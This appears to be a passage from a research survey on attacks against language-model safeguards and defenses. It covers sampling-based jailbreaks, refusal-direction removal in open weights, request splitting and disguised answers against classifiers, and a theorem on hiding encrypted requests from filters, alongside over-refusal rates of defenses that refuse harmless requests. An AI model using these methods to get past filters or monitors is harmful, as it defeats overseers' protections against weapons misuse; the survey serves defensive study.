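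The team ran Boa on eight open models with 128 harmful requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, Boa found harmful answers to 24% of the requests with the model's default top-p sampling and to more than 90% with top-k sampling.

Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to how the two methods treat unlikely tokens. Suppose safety training gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 95%. Top-p sampling with p at 0.9 keeps only that word, because its probability already exceeds 0.9, so the model always starts to refuse. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of words, however improbable they are, and one of them may begin a harmful answer. A rule that removes unlikely openings can therefore hide how little the training changed the rest of the answer.

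For 30 of the 128 requests, Boa found no harmful answer under the default settings but found one under every alternative that Lin and colleagues tried. They take this as support for an earlier hypothesis that safety training fits too closely to a model's default settings. The evidence is suggestive, but on this model the default search ran out of time for about 70% of the requests and finished without finding a harmful answer for only about 6%. With more time, it might have found harmful answers to some of the 30.

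The discovery rates are also a poor guide to how often a user would see a harmful answer. The oracle checks whether at least one harmful answer exists above the limit, and a guided search finds answers that random sampling would rarely produce. Random sampling with as many tokens as Boa had used found harmful answers to only 12% of the requests under the default settings, half of Boa's rate. The limit also depends on the sampling method. Top-k sampling can spread probability over more answers, which lowers the average and therefore the limit. This may account for part of the gap.

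Tests that consider only the model's most likely answer are even less informative. Lin and colleagues tested prompts that an automated attack had written for Qwen 3 8B. Greedy search produced a harmful answer for 13% of the prompts, while Boa found harmful answers for 47%. A prompt that appears to have failed may therefore have come close to succeeding.

Better training can make a model's safety depend less on its sampling settings. When Lin and colleagues tested a model trained to stay safe while its activations were disturbed, Boa found no harmful answers under the default settings and found them for only 2.3% of the requests under top-k sampling. Training on Qi and colleagues' recovery examples also made a model much more resistant to changes in its sampling settings.

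Lin and colleagues tested only open models, where users can choose any sampling method. A provider that fixes the temperature and sampling method can test its model under the exact settings users will get. Attackers can then no longer choose the sampling method, but they can still choose how many attempts to make. If the provider lets users change the settings, it has to test the combinations too.

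## What changes when the weights are public?

Anyone who downloads a model can run it without SafeDecoding, TrajGuard or capping, because these defenses are part of the software that runs the model. The provider's advantage therefore passes to the user. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists protections that only a hosted model can have: input filters, rate limits, monitoring and access that the provider can withdraw.

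The permanent weight edit that Arditi and colleagues described produces an ordinary model file that needs no steering code, so once one person makes the edit and shares the file, anyone who downloads it can use the edited model. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) reports that thousands of such models are already online.

The publisher has to build any defense into the weights before release. After that, attackers can study the defense in private and keep trying until something works. They can also use attacks developed after the release, because the publisher cannot update copies that people have already downloaded. By contrast, Anthropic hosts Fable 5, so it could adjust the model's biology filters two months after releasing it.

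Ordinary improvements in safety training have not solved the problem. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared five pairs of older and newer open models and found that the newer ones were not always harder to strip of refusals. Safeguards against harmful fine-tuning have not solved it either. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, raised attack success against such safeguards from below 10% to between 16% and 96% without any fine-tuning. Several teams have therefore designed defenses against the removal of the refusal direction.

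### Teaching a model to refuse without its refusal direction

One defense is to carry out the attack during training. ReFAT (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) removes the refusal direction from the model's activations while training it to refuse harmful requests, so the model has to learn to recognize harm without relying on that direction. The training also includes harmful requests with the direction left in place, and ordinary requests so that the model stays useful. The refusal direction shifts as the weights change, so ReFAT recomputes it every few steps.

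Yu and colleagues hoped that this would also protect against jailbreak prompts. They had found that four different kinds of jailbreak all pushed activations away from the refusal direction. When they reset the activations along that direction to their usual value for harmful requests, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. Removing the direction in training could therefore simulate many kinds of attack. ReFAT also needs only about 50% more forward passes than ordinary fine-tuning, while a method that searches for new jailbreak prompts during training needs more than 2,500 times as many.

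*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRefusal, which removes the direction at random places. It selects each layer with a probability of one half, then each token within a selected layer with the same probability, so any given activation loses the direction a quarter of the time. It also trains on harmful prefills followed by refusals, as Qi and colleagues did. The table shows how often each team's removal attack succeeded before and after training.

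| Model | ReFAT | DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% to 10.4% | 92.5% to 0.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% to 18.8% | 78.9% to 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% to 21.1% | 94.8% to 0%, with a direction from another version of the model |
| Llama 2 7B | Not tested | 90.4% to 36.9% |

The starting rates for the same model differ because the teams used different requests and judges, so the table can't be used to tell which method is better. It does show that protection depends on the model. DeepRefusal still let more than a third of the attacks on Llama 2 succeed, and on Mistral, requests disguised as programming tasks still succeeded 73.5% of the time. With ReFAT, some jailbreaks still worked when they got the model to answer in Italian or slang, probably because Yu and colleagues had computed the direction from standard English.

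More frequent removal during training gives more protection but also more over-refusal. Xie and colleagues varied the probability of removal on Llama 3. The removal attack's success rate was 73.5% at a probability of 0.3, 3.3% at 0.5, and zero at 1. At the same three settings, the model refused 23.5%, 28.5%, and 49.5% of harmless requests that sound alarming.

A model can also keep refusing after its refusal direction is removed, yet continue a harmful answer that an attacker has started for it. When Llama 3 was trained with DeepRefusal but without the prefill examples, the removal attack still failed, but harmful prefills succeeded 83.7% of the time.

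### Spreading refusal over a longer answer

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, attribute models' vulnerability to abliteration to the wording of refusals. Models tend to decline harmful requests with the same short formula, which may be why a single direction captures so much of the refusal behavior. The paper's defense, Extended-Refusal, trains the model to give a neutral overview of the topic, then refuse, then explain the ethical reasons. The training data contained 4,289 such refusals and 5,711 ordinary answers.

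| Model | Refusals after removal, ordinary version | Refusals after removal, Extended-Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% |

The training lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by only about one percentage point. The attack did more damage to the defended models than to the ordinary ones. On Llama 2, the MMLU score fell from 46.4 to 41.8 after the attack, and 11% of the responses were no longer coherent. This damage helps the defender because an attacker who wants a capable model gets a worse one.

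Abu Shairah and colleagues also measured the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. In the smallest Qwen model, the attack reduced this distance by 38% in the ordinary version and by 13% in the defended one. This fits their explanation that longer refusals spread the signal over more directions, although it does not rule out others. The evidence covers only three small models and attacks that remove one direction. Removing several directions might work better against a spread-out signal.

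### Hiding the signal or faking it

Attackers usually find the refusal direction by comparing a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, so a defender can also try to make those averages more alike. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, August 2026) proposes a method for this called AMRA. Suppose a layer responds to a harmful request by writing (4, 0), where the first number triggers refusal. AMRA edits the layer to write a small random vector instead, such as (0.1, −0.1), and edits the later layers to treat this vector as they used to treat (4, 0). The model should behave as before, but the averages now differ much less.

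The later layers can only partly undo the change, because real activations rarely match the edited pattern exactly. On Llama 3 8B, both the side effects and the benefit were small. Truong used a score that is higher when a model leans more toward refusal. The attack lowered it from 10.0 to 5.7 without the defense and from 10.2 to 7.8 with it. On Gemma 2 9B, the defense raised the score after the attack from −16.0 to −1.3, but it also cut accuracy on school mathematics problems from 56.2% to 33.6% before any attack. AMRA is also useless if the unprotected weights are already public, since an attacker can edit those instead.

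Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO), which Muhamed and colleagues published in September 2026, leaves the real refusal signal unchanged and adds a stronger false one. It rewrites a few little-used neurons so that they respond to the refusal direction and write a large vector at right angles to it. Their response grows roughly with the square of the refusal signal, so harmless requests activate them much less.

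Suppose harmful and harmless requests originally differ by (4, 0) on average, and the decoy adds (0, 40) to the harmful ones. The measured difference becomes (4, 40), which points almost entirely at the decoy. Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how much of the real refusal direction such an attack can hit:

overlap ≤ (refusal part of the measured difference) / (strength of the weakest direction removed)

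The vector (4, 40) has a length of about 40.2, so the overlap here is 4/40.2, or about 0.1. Removing a direction with this overlap takes away only 0.1², or about 1%, of the refusal signal.

An attacker can respond by removing more directions, which forces the defender to add more decoys. If the total strength of the decoys is limited, each of k equally strong decoys can have at most 1/√k of the strength of a single one, so four decoys would each be at most half as strong. The defender therefore has to guess which kind of attack to prepare for. In one test, going from one group of decoy neurons to four raised the success rate of the simplest attack from 10% to 27%, but lowered the success rate of an attack on 16 directions from 5% to 2%.

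Each DDO run takes about two minutes on one graphics processor and needs no fine-tuning. Muhamed and colleagues compared it with several trained defenses on Llama 3 8B. Two of these, Circuit Breakers and RepBend, train a model to change the activations that lead to harmful answers. For the automated editing tool, the table reports the success rate of the best of 200 attempts. The adaptive attack searches the defended model again after each change for what remains.

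| Defense | Standard removal | Automated editing tool | Adaptive attack, worst case | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | Not reported | 94.8% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% | 60.4% |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% | 95.6% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% | 98.4% |
| DDO | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65%, with eight decoy groups | 91.6% |

All four defenses do very well in the first column but fail more than half the time in the third. ReFAT also made the model refuse far more harmless requests than Yu and colleagues had reported for Llama 3, where over-refusal hardly changed. The adaptive attack did make the models worse at conversation. After the attack, the model defended by DDO scored 5.8 out of 10 for answer quality, compared with 7.9 for the original Llama 3 before any attack.

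DDO's main advantage is that it also worked on other models. It held the success rate of standard removal to 8% or less on five further model families, while Circuit Breakers let through 78% of the attacks on Qwen 3 8B and RepBend let through 81% of those on Mistral 7B.

*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) uses a related trick. One small addition to the model plants a false signal at the layer where attackers look, and another at the next layer cancels it so that the model's behavior doesn't change. On four Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, this raised the lowest refusal rate an automated search could reach from 16% to 72% on average. The search was limited to edits that barely changed the model's ordinary behavior.

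### Making harmful and harmless requests look alike

A decoy leaves the real refusal signal in place for an attacker who can see past it. The defense INSEP, from November 2026, tries to remove the difference that attackers measure. Brugere and colleagues define the *separability* of harmful and harmless requests along the refusal direction as

d = (difference between the two average projections)² / (sum of the two variances)

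where the variance measures how widely each group's projections spread around their average. In the earlier example, the harmful requests had projections of 5 and 7 and the harmless ones 1 and 3. The averages are 6 and 2 and each variance is 1, so d is 4²/2, or 8. The model cannot lower d just by making its activations smaller. Halving every projection gives averages of 3 and 1 and variances of 0.25, and d is still 8. To lower it, training has to make the two groups overlap.

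At each training step, the program picks the harmful and harmless requests that are easiest to tell apart and adjusts the model to reduce their separation. Other parts of the training objective preserve the model's original refusals and ordinary answers, and teach it to refuse after an agreeable prefill. These parts are necessary because the model could also reduce the separation by losing the ability to recognize harm.

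To refuse only harmful requests, the model must still distinguish them from harmless ones somehow. INSEP moves the information that distinguishes them to where comparing averages does not reveal it. Brugere and colleagues expect that future attackers may look for more complicated patterns.

They compared INSEP with six other defenses on eight open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using four attacks that edit weights and one that uses prefills. They trained every defense three times on each model. The other defenses were ReFAT, AMRA, Circuit Breakers, ART, LAT and Booster. ART, which Kuo and colleagues proposed as an addition to other safeguards, also trains a model to refuse without its refusal direction. LAT trains a model while disturbing its activations, and Booster was designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5 7B. Harm is a classifier's score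 from 0 to 1 for how far the model complied with harmful requests.

| Defense | Average harm, five attacks | Harm after standard removal | Highest harm, any attack | Responses that address the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 99% |
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 99% |
| ART | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 97% |
| LAT | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 83% |
| Booster | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 98% |
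| Circuit Breakers | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 99% |
| ReFAT | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 99% |
| AMRA | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 53% |

AMRA has the lowest harm, but mainly because it damaged the model. Nearly half of its responses did not address the question, and many were incoherent. To allow for this, Brugere and colleagues score each defense by multiplying three numbers: one minus the average harm, the worst of three measures of response quality, and the share of general knowledge the model kept. On Qwen, INSEP scores 0.86 and AMRA scores 0.42, slightly below the undefended model's score.

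INSEP had the highest score on all eight models, with an average of 0.80. Circuit Breakers came next with 0.56, and the undefended models averaged 0.47. Every defense except INSEP did worse than no defense on at least two models. When only the most successful attack counted, INSEP still scored highest on every model except Mistral 7B.

INSEP had some advantages in this comparison. It was the only defense trained against prefills, and its developers chose its training data by testing options on the same models, while the other defenses ran with their published settings. Most of the rivals that the team tuned improved. On Qwen, however, the best of these still scored only 0.76 on average, while INSEP scored 0.78 against the attack that worked best against it.

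The attackers' example requests largely overlapped with INSEP's training data, but the defense also held up against entirely different requests. Brugere and colleagues did not test DDO, DeepRefusal or Extended-Refusal. They also did not test attackers who train a direction on the defended model, as Wollschläger and colleagues do, instead of comparing averages. The adaptive attack on Llama 3 shows that this kind of test can change a result considerably.

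They also left out harmful fine-tuning, as did the DeepRefusal and DDO papers. This is the most important omission, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune them. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, a handful of training steps undid Llama 2's safety training. Muhamed and colleagues reply that most people who remove refusals use ready-made tools that require no training. If so, these defenses could stop many casual attackers but do little against a determined one.

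### Does later training undo a built-in change?

People often fine-tune open models for ordinary purposes, which could weaken a built-in defense by accident. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) studied how well built-in steering survives fine-tuning. They edited the weights of five models (3 to 14 billion parameters), once to remove refusals and once to shorten answers. They then trained the edited models on general instructions or with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). About 0.1% of the example answers in the instruction data were refusals.

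| Average over five models | Original | After the edit | After instruction training | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of brief answers, in tokens | 108 | 61 | 69 | 59 |

Instruction training undid 69% of the effect of the edit that removes refusals, while RLHF undid only 2%. The two kinds of training used different data, however. The instruction data contained refusals to imitate, whereas RLHF only gave harmful answers a low score, so the difference does not show that RLHF generally undoes less of the edit. Results also varied by model, with SOLAR 10.7B refusing as often as it had before the edit and Llama 3 8B regaining a little under half of its refusals.

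Training restored on average only 0.4% of what the edit had removed from the weights, and never more than 0.8%, so the models had learned another way to refuse. This agrees with the evidence that refusal does not depend on a single direction, and helps explain why ReFAT and DeepRefusal can work.

A small number of refusals in ordinary training data can repair some of the damage, which is mildly encouraging for defenders. But someone who wants a model without refusals can leave those examples out. And if training can work around an edit that removes refusals, it may also work around one that strengthens them. Glass and colleagues did not test a protective edit, but they advise developers to check built-in steering again after any further training. Other built-in defenses may need the same check, since Gemma 2 9B lost most of its deeper refusal training after a short round of ordinary instruction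 tuning.

### Can a model resist steering by itself?

The most durable protection would be a model that detects steering and corrects for it. Llama 3.3 70B occasionally does something similar without being trained to. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues asked models to explain simple tasks while steering them toward an unrelated topic (*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, 2026). When Llama was asked how to calculate a probability while being steered toward body positions, it began to write about standing and sitting. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well, although the steering was still active.

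Llama restarted in this way in 7.4% of about 4,900 responses, and the new attempt was better in 3.8% of all responses. The rate was below 1% in four smaller models. It was zero in nearly 8,000 responses without steering, so the restarts are not just normal behavior for these models. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so these figures exclude any less explicit recoveries.

A further test suggests that the model was reacting to its own text rather than to a change in its activations. McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic beginnings to an unsteered Llama, which restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering.

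Staying on topic after the restart is harder to explain. Relevant text already in the answer helps the model stay relevant, so the team compared three continuations under the same steering. With no earlier text, the continuation scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance. After a relevant passage of the same length as the correction, it scored 30.4, and the model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. About half of the improvement comes from having relevant text to follow. The rest may come from the correction providing better context than other relevant text, or the correction may activate some mechanism that counteracts the steering.

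An instruction to stop and return to the topic raised the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 14.8%. After fine-tuning on examples of self-correction, Llama 3.1 8B restarted more often, but its corrections were no more likely to succeed.

McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering toward harmful answers, where models may recover less often. A model that has lost its refusals stays on topic when it answers a harmful question, so it would have to detect the harm rather than an obvious mistake, such as using cookery terms to explain how to organize closets.

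Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report whether someone had added a steering vector and which concept it represented. On 121 concepts that had not appeared in training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the vectors and named the right concept 71.2% of the time. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. No model reported steering when there was none.

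In theory, a vector is easier to detect if it is strong compared with the natural variation of activations along its direction. Consistent with this, Gemma 2 9B missed nearly all weak vectors but detected more than 90% once the strength reached a certain level. It also detected most vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as those built by the method used in its training, but hardly any that pointed elsewhere. An attacker who builds vectors by another method could therefore go unnoticed.

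Detection did not help the models resist. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of them toward wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave the wrong answer more often after the detection training. Gemma's rate rose from 14% to 40%. The increase is partly a side effect of the training. Strong steering often made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the answer they were steered toward.

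The training also weakened refusals. Without any steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1%. When steered toward compliance, its rate was 32 to 36 percentage points higher than the original model's. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that the model turns the added vector into a signal it can report, but that this signal does not cancel the vector's effect on the answer. Such a report might still be useful if it could trigger a safeguard, but the user of a downloaded model decides whether any safeguard runs.

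Effective resistance to steering would create a problem for defenders who also steer. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model cannot distinguish helpful steering from hostile steering. Llama 3.3 70B, which sometimes recovers from steering, is also one of the models that capping made safer. If it resisted every change to its activations, attackers who downloaded it would have a harder time removing its refusals, but a provider hosting the same weights could no longer use capping as a defense.

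## What can a defender gain by watching instead of steering?

A provider can also have a classifier read the conversation and stop the answer if it looks dangerous. This gives attackers less to copy than steering does. Reversing a steering vector that makes a model cautious makes the model compliant. Reversing the classifier's output would only change which answers the provider blocks, because that output never enters the model's calculations.

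An attacker could still use a classifier as a guide, by changing a request little by little and keeping the changes that lower the classifier's score, but only if the attacker can see that score. A user of a hosted model sees at most that the service blocked a request, and cannot switch the classifier off. Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave the classifier out, so defenders have this advantage only with hosted models.

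### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's best-documented classifiers look for requests that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the company built the first version:

1. The developers write a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is not. They call this list a constitution, but it is separate from the one that describes Claude's values.
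2. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers of each kind. Other programs translate and paraphrase them or add known jailbreaks.
3. The developers fine-tune two language models on these examples. One reads the user's input. The other reads the answer and estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops.

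The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets detailed answers to most of the dangerous questions in a field. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. But the prototype refused far more requests than later versions did.

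A later version was practical enough to deploy. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. In automated tests, the protected model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. The thousands of hours of human testing therefore provide little evidence about this later version.

### Judging the whole exchange

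*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed. Some attackers broke a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces that the model could put back together. Others got the model to disguise its answer, so a classifier reading only the answer did not flag it.

Such disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. Cunningham and colleagues worry about the size of the gap between the two attacks because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that do even less damage.

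Their solution is an *exchange classifier*, which reads the prompt and then the answer as the model writes it. Seeing both together makes it easier to recognize strange wording in the answer as a code that the prompt set up.

To compare the systems, the team counted *high-risk vulnerabilities*, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older system and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. They also found four attacks that got the older system to answer all eight questions, which took an average of 27 hours each to find. They found only one such attack against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, but the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run.

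### A cheap first stage

Most conversations are harmless, so a provider can save money by having a small classifier read everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The average cost is

cost of first stage + share passed on × cost of second stage

The first such system ran a small classifier on every exchange, using about a third of the larger classifier's compute, and passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the total is 0.33 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it only sends exchanges to the larger classifier and does not refuse any itself.

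Replacing the small classifier with a probe means the first stage adds almost no computation, because a probe only takes a weighted sum of activations the model has already computed. In an example with open models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a large model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate language model.

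Training the probe is harder than running it, because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, while the harmful part may begin hundreds of tokens in. Applying that label to every token would penalize the probe for correctly giving the harmless beginning a low score. The team therefore weights each token in proportion to the exponential of its harm score. Three tokens with scores of −2, 0 and 3 would get about 1%, 5% and 95% of the weight, so training concentrates on the passages that look most harmful.

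Averaging the scores over 16 tokens prevents a single odd word from stopping an answer. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is about −1.4, which corresponds to a 20% probability of harm. The token that scored 8 would alone have given a probability above 99.9%.

When set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, the probe held the attack success rate to about 1.4% on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. At the same refusal rate, a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, did only slightly better. Combining the two worked much better than using either alone.

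The probe and the Haiku classifier complement each other because they tend to miss different attacks. Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of attacks, and the provider blocks whatever either one flags. If their errors are independent, only 0.25% of attacks get past both, compared with 5% if they miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. One likely reason is that a disguised request can fool a separate classifier, but the probe reads the activations of the protected model, which has to represent the request's real meaning to answer it.

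The final system, tested with Claude Sonnet 4.5, runs the probe on every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the Haiku classifier, where it gives the two scores almost equal weight. Since the probe takes almost no compute, average compute falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, which accounts for the eightfold saving the team reports.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
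|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving is certain, but the gain in robustness is less so. The oldest and newest systems had 14 vulnerabilities between them, and if the newest were no more robust, it would still have at most one of these about 15% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together provide better evidence that judging the whole exchange helps, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest system's rate. The team also changed some of the questions and rewards between tests, which may account for some of the difference.

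A refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, is very low, but the refusals are probably not spread evenly across users. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If biologists sent 1% of all requests and received all the refusals, the service would refuse 5% of their requests.

### After a request is blocked

Anthropic says that when the classifiers around Claude Fable 5.1 decline a request, the API reports a refusal and names the category. A developer can then have another model answer, so a false alarm does less harm to the user. Attackers can also learn from the category which kind of content set off the classifier, but not how close they came to getting through.

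Anthropic also keeps the data from Fable 5.1 for 30 days, with exceptions only by express permission. Such records let a provider connect requests that look individually harmless, and check old conversations for an attack it discovers later.

A case that Anthropic made public in September 2026 shows how hard the judgment can be. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that aimed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Because grant applications are ordinary scientific paperwork, a classifier had to recognize the danger in the research itself.

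Classifiers also protect only the traffic they read. Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million contractor chats over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Software errors can also leave output unprotected. In the 2025 test, Sharma and colleagues found that one apparent universal jailbreak exploited a bug that delivered up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

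### Monitors that describe activations in words

A probe detects only what its developers trained it to detect. A newer kind of monitor translates activations into ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. A closer reconstruction implies that the description contains more information about the activation.

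This training does not directly reward true or even readable descriptions, although in the team's tests the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Running a full-sized model to describe every activation would take far more compute than running a probe, so such a monitor makes more sense for conversations already flagged by one that uses less compute.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, said in December 2026 that the company already runs production monitors based on tools of this kind. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, adds that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The team is mainly concerned about misbehavior by the models themselves. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less. But the same tools could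 also help against misuse by showing a reviewer how the model interpreted a disguised request.

### Retries, bans and correlated failures

Classifiers, like any other safeguard, are vulnerable to repeated attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past them, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

A provider can interrupt the series by banning accounts. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and b the chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban. The chance of succeeding before the ban is

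p / (p + (1 − p)b)

With a p of 1% and a b of 10%, this is about 9%. With ten accounts, an attacker's chance is back to about 62%. Bans force the attacker to keep finding new accounts, but they don't make any single attempt less likely to succeed. How much they help depends on how hard it is to open an account.

Banning people after a single flagged request would be a mistake. If the classifiers flag 0.05% of harmless requests at random, someone who sends 1,000 of them has a 39% chance of at least one flag. The share of an account's requests that the classifiers refuse is a better sign of an attack. Cunningham and colleagues counted attack attempts only from users with a refusal rate above 5%, a hundred times the average on ordinary traffic. But a biologist could have a similar rate, so someone should read the conversations before closing the account.

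The 63% also assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, which they often do not. Suppose 10% of attackers have a method that works one time in ten, and the other 90% have a method that never works. The average success rate per attempt is still 1%, but after 100 attempts only about 10% of attackers have succeeded, because the rest gain nothing by repeating a method that never works.

Successes are correlated too, which helps attackers. If someone needed answers to eight questions and had an independent 1% chance of getting each one, the probability of getting all eight on the first try would be 10^−16. A universal jailbreak removes that obstacle, because a method that works on one question usually works on the others.

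Persistent attackers also learn from their failures and can automate much of the work. Nobody in the paid testing program found a universal jailbreak that made the probe-free two-stage system answer in as much detail as an unprotected model. Experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had built its own automated system for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* compares it with human testing of the company's biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The automated system did better in 23 of 24 comparisons and needed no more than 48 hours, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*. Human testing alone had therefore made the classifiers look more robust than they were. A provider can use such a system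 to find and fix weaknesses, while an outsider running a similar search risks having the provider close their accounts.

### A theorem on the limits of filters

For some models, no fast filter outside the model can recognize every harmful prompt. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove this under four assumptions:

- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
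- The filter's developers can query the model, but the filter cannot read its weights or activations.
- Innocent prompts vary widely, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through.
- *Time-lock puzzles* exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a long, predictable amount of computation to solve.

The proof uses a puzzle from 1996. The solver squares a number again and again, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret prime numbers. If n is 33 and the starting number is 2, the results are 4, 16, 25, 31 and so on.

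Finding the billionth result this way takes a billion squarings. But someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can first divide the exponent, 2 to the power of a billion, by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 20. The remainder is 16, so the answer is the remainder when 2^16 is divided by 33. That is 31, and finding it takes only four squarings. Anyone can factor 33, but ordinary computers can't factor a number with many hundreds of digits. Quantum computers could break this puzzle, but newer puzzles use problems that quantum computers may not be able to solve.

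In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the solution to such a puzzle. The result looks like random digits. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose its words, so the attacker can substitute these digits to generate an innocent-looking prompt. The target model recovers the digits from the choice of words, solves the puzzle and carries out the hidden request. The filter does not have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot tell this prompt from an innocent one.

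The theorem shows that a model like this could exist, not that any current model works this way. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their construction is contrived, but reply that attackers have exploited contrived weaknesses before, as in a 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts. Anthropic's older classifiers had a milder form of the same problem, because the model could reassemble requests that its input classifier did not recognize.

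Ball and colleagues also prove stronger versions of the result, in which the filter fails even with far more computing power than the model. In these versions, the model either shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key that the attacker uses. Such a model is designed to cooperate with attackers, so these results matter more for a provider that distrusts its own model than for ordinary misuse.

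The theorem for output filters is stronger in that it applies to a filter that sees both the prompt and the answer, even if it has more computing power than the model. For any model, there is a similar one whose harmful answers the filter cannot distinguish from harmless ones. The theorem is weaker in that it holds only for a specially chosen definition of harm, under which judging an answer means solving a puzzle that would take any practical filter too long. Ball and colleagues have in mind harms that are hard to foresee, such as the effects of a complicated business plan.

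In most misuse, the person asking for dangerous instructions has to be able to understand them, so another reader with the same knowledge could usually recognize the harm. A private code between the user and the model would be an exception, and Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block attempts to set one up.

Filters that read activations fall outside the theorem because they are not external to the model. In the construction, the model must decrypt the hidden request before acting on it, and a probe could read the activations at that point. The probe might still miss the request, because the model might represent it in a way that a simple weighted sum cannot detect.

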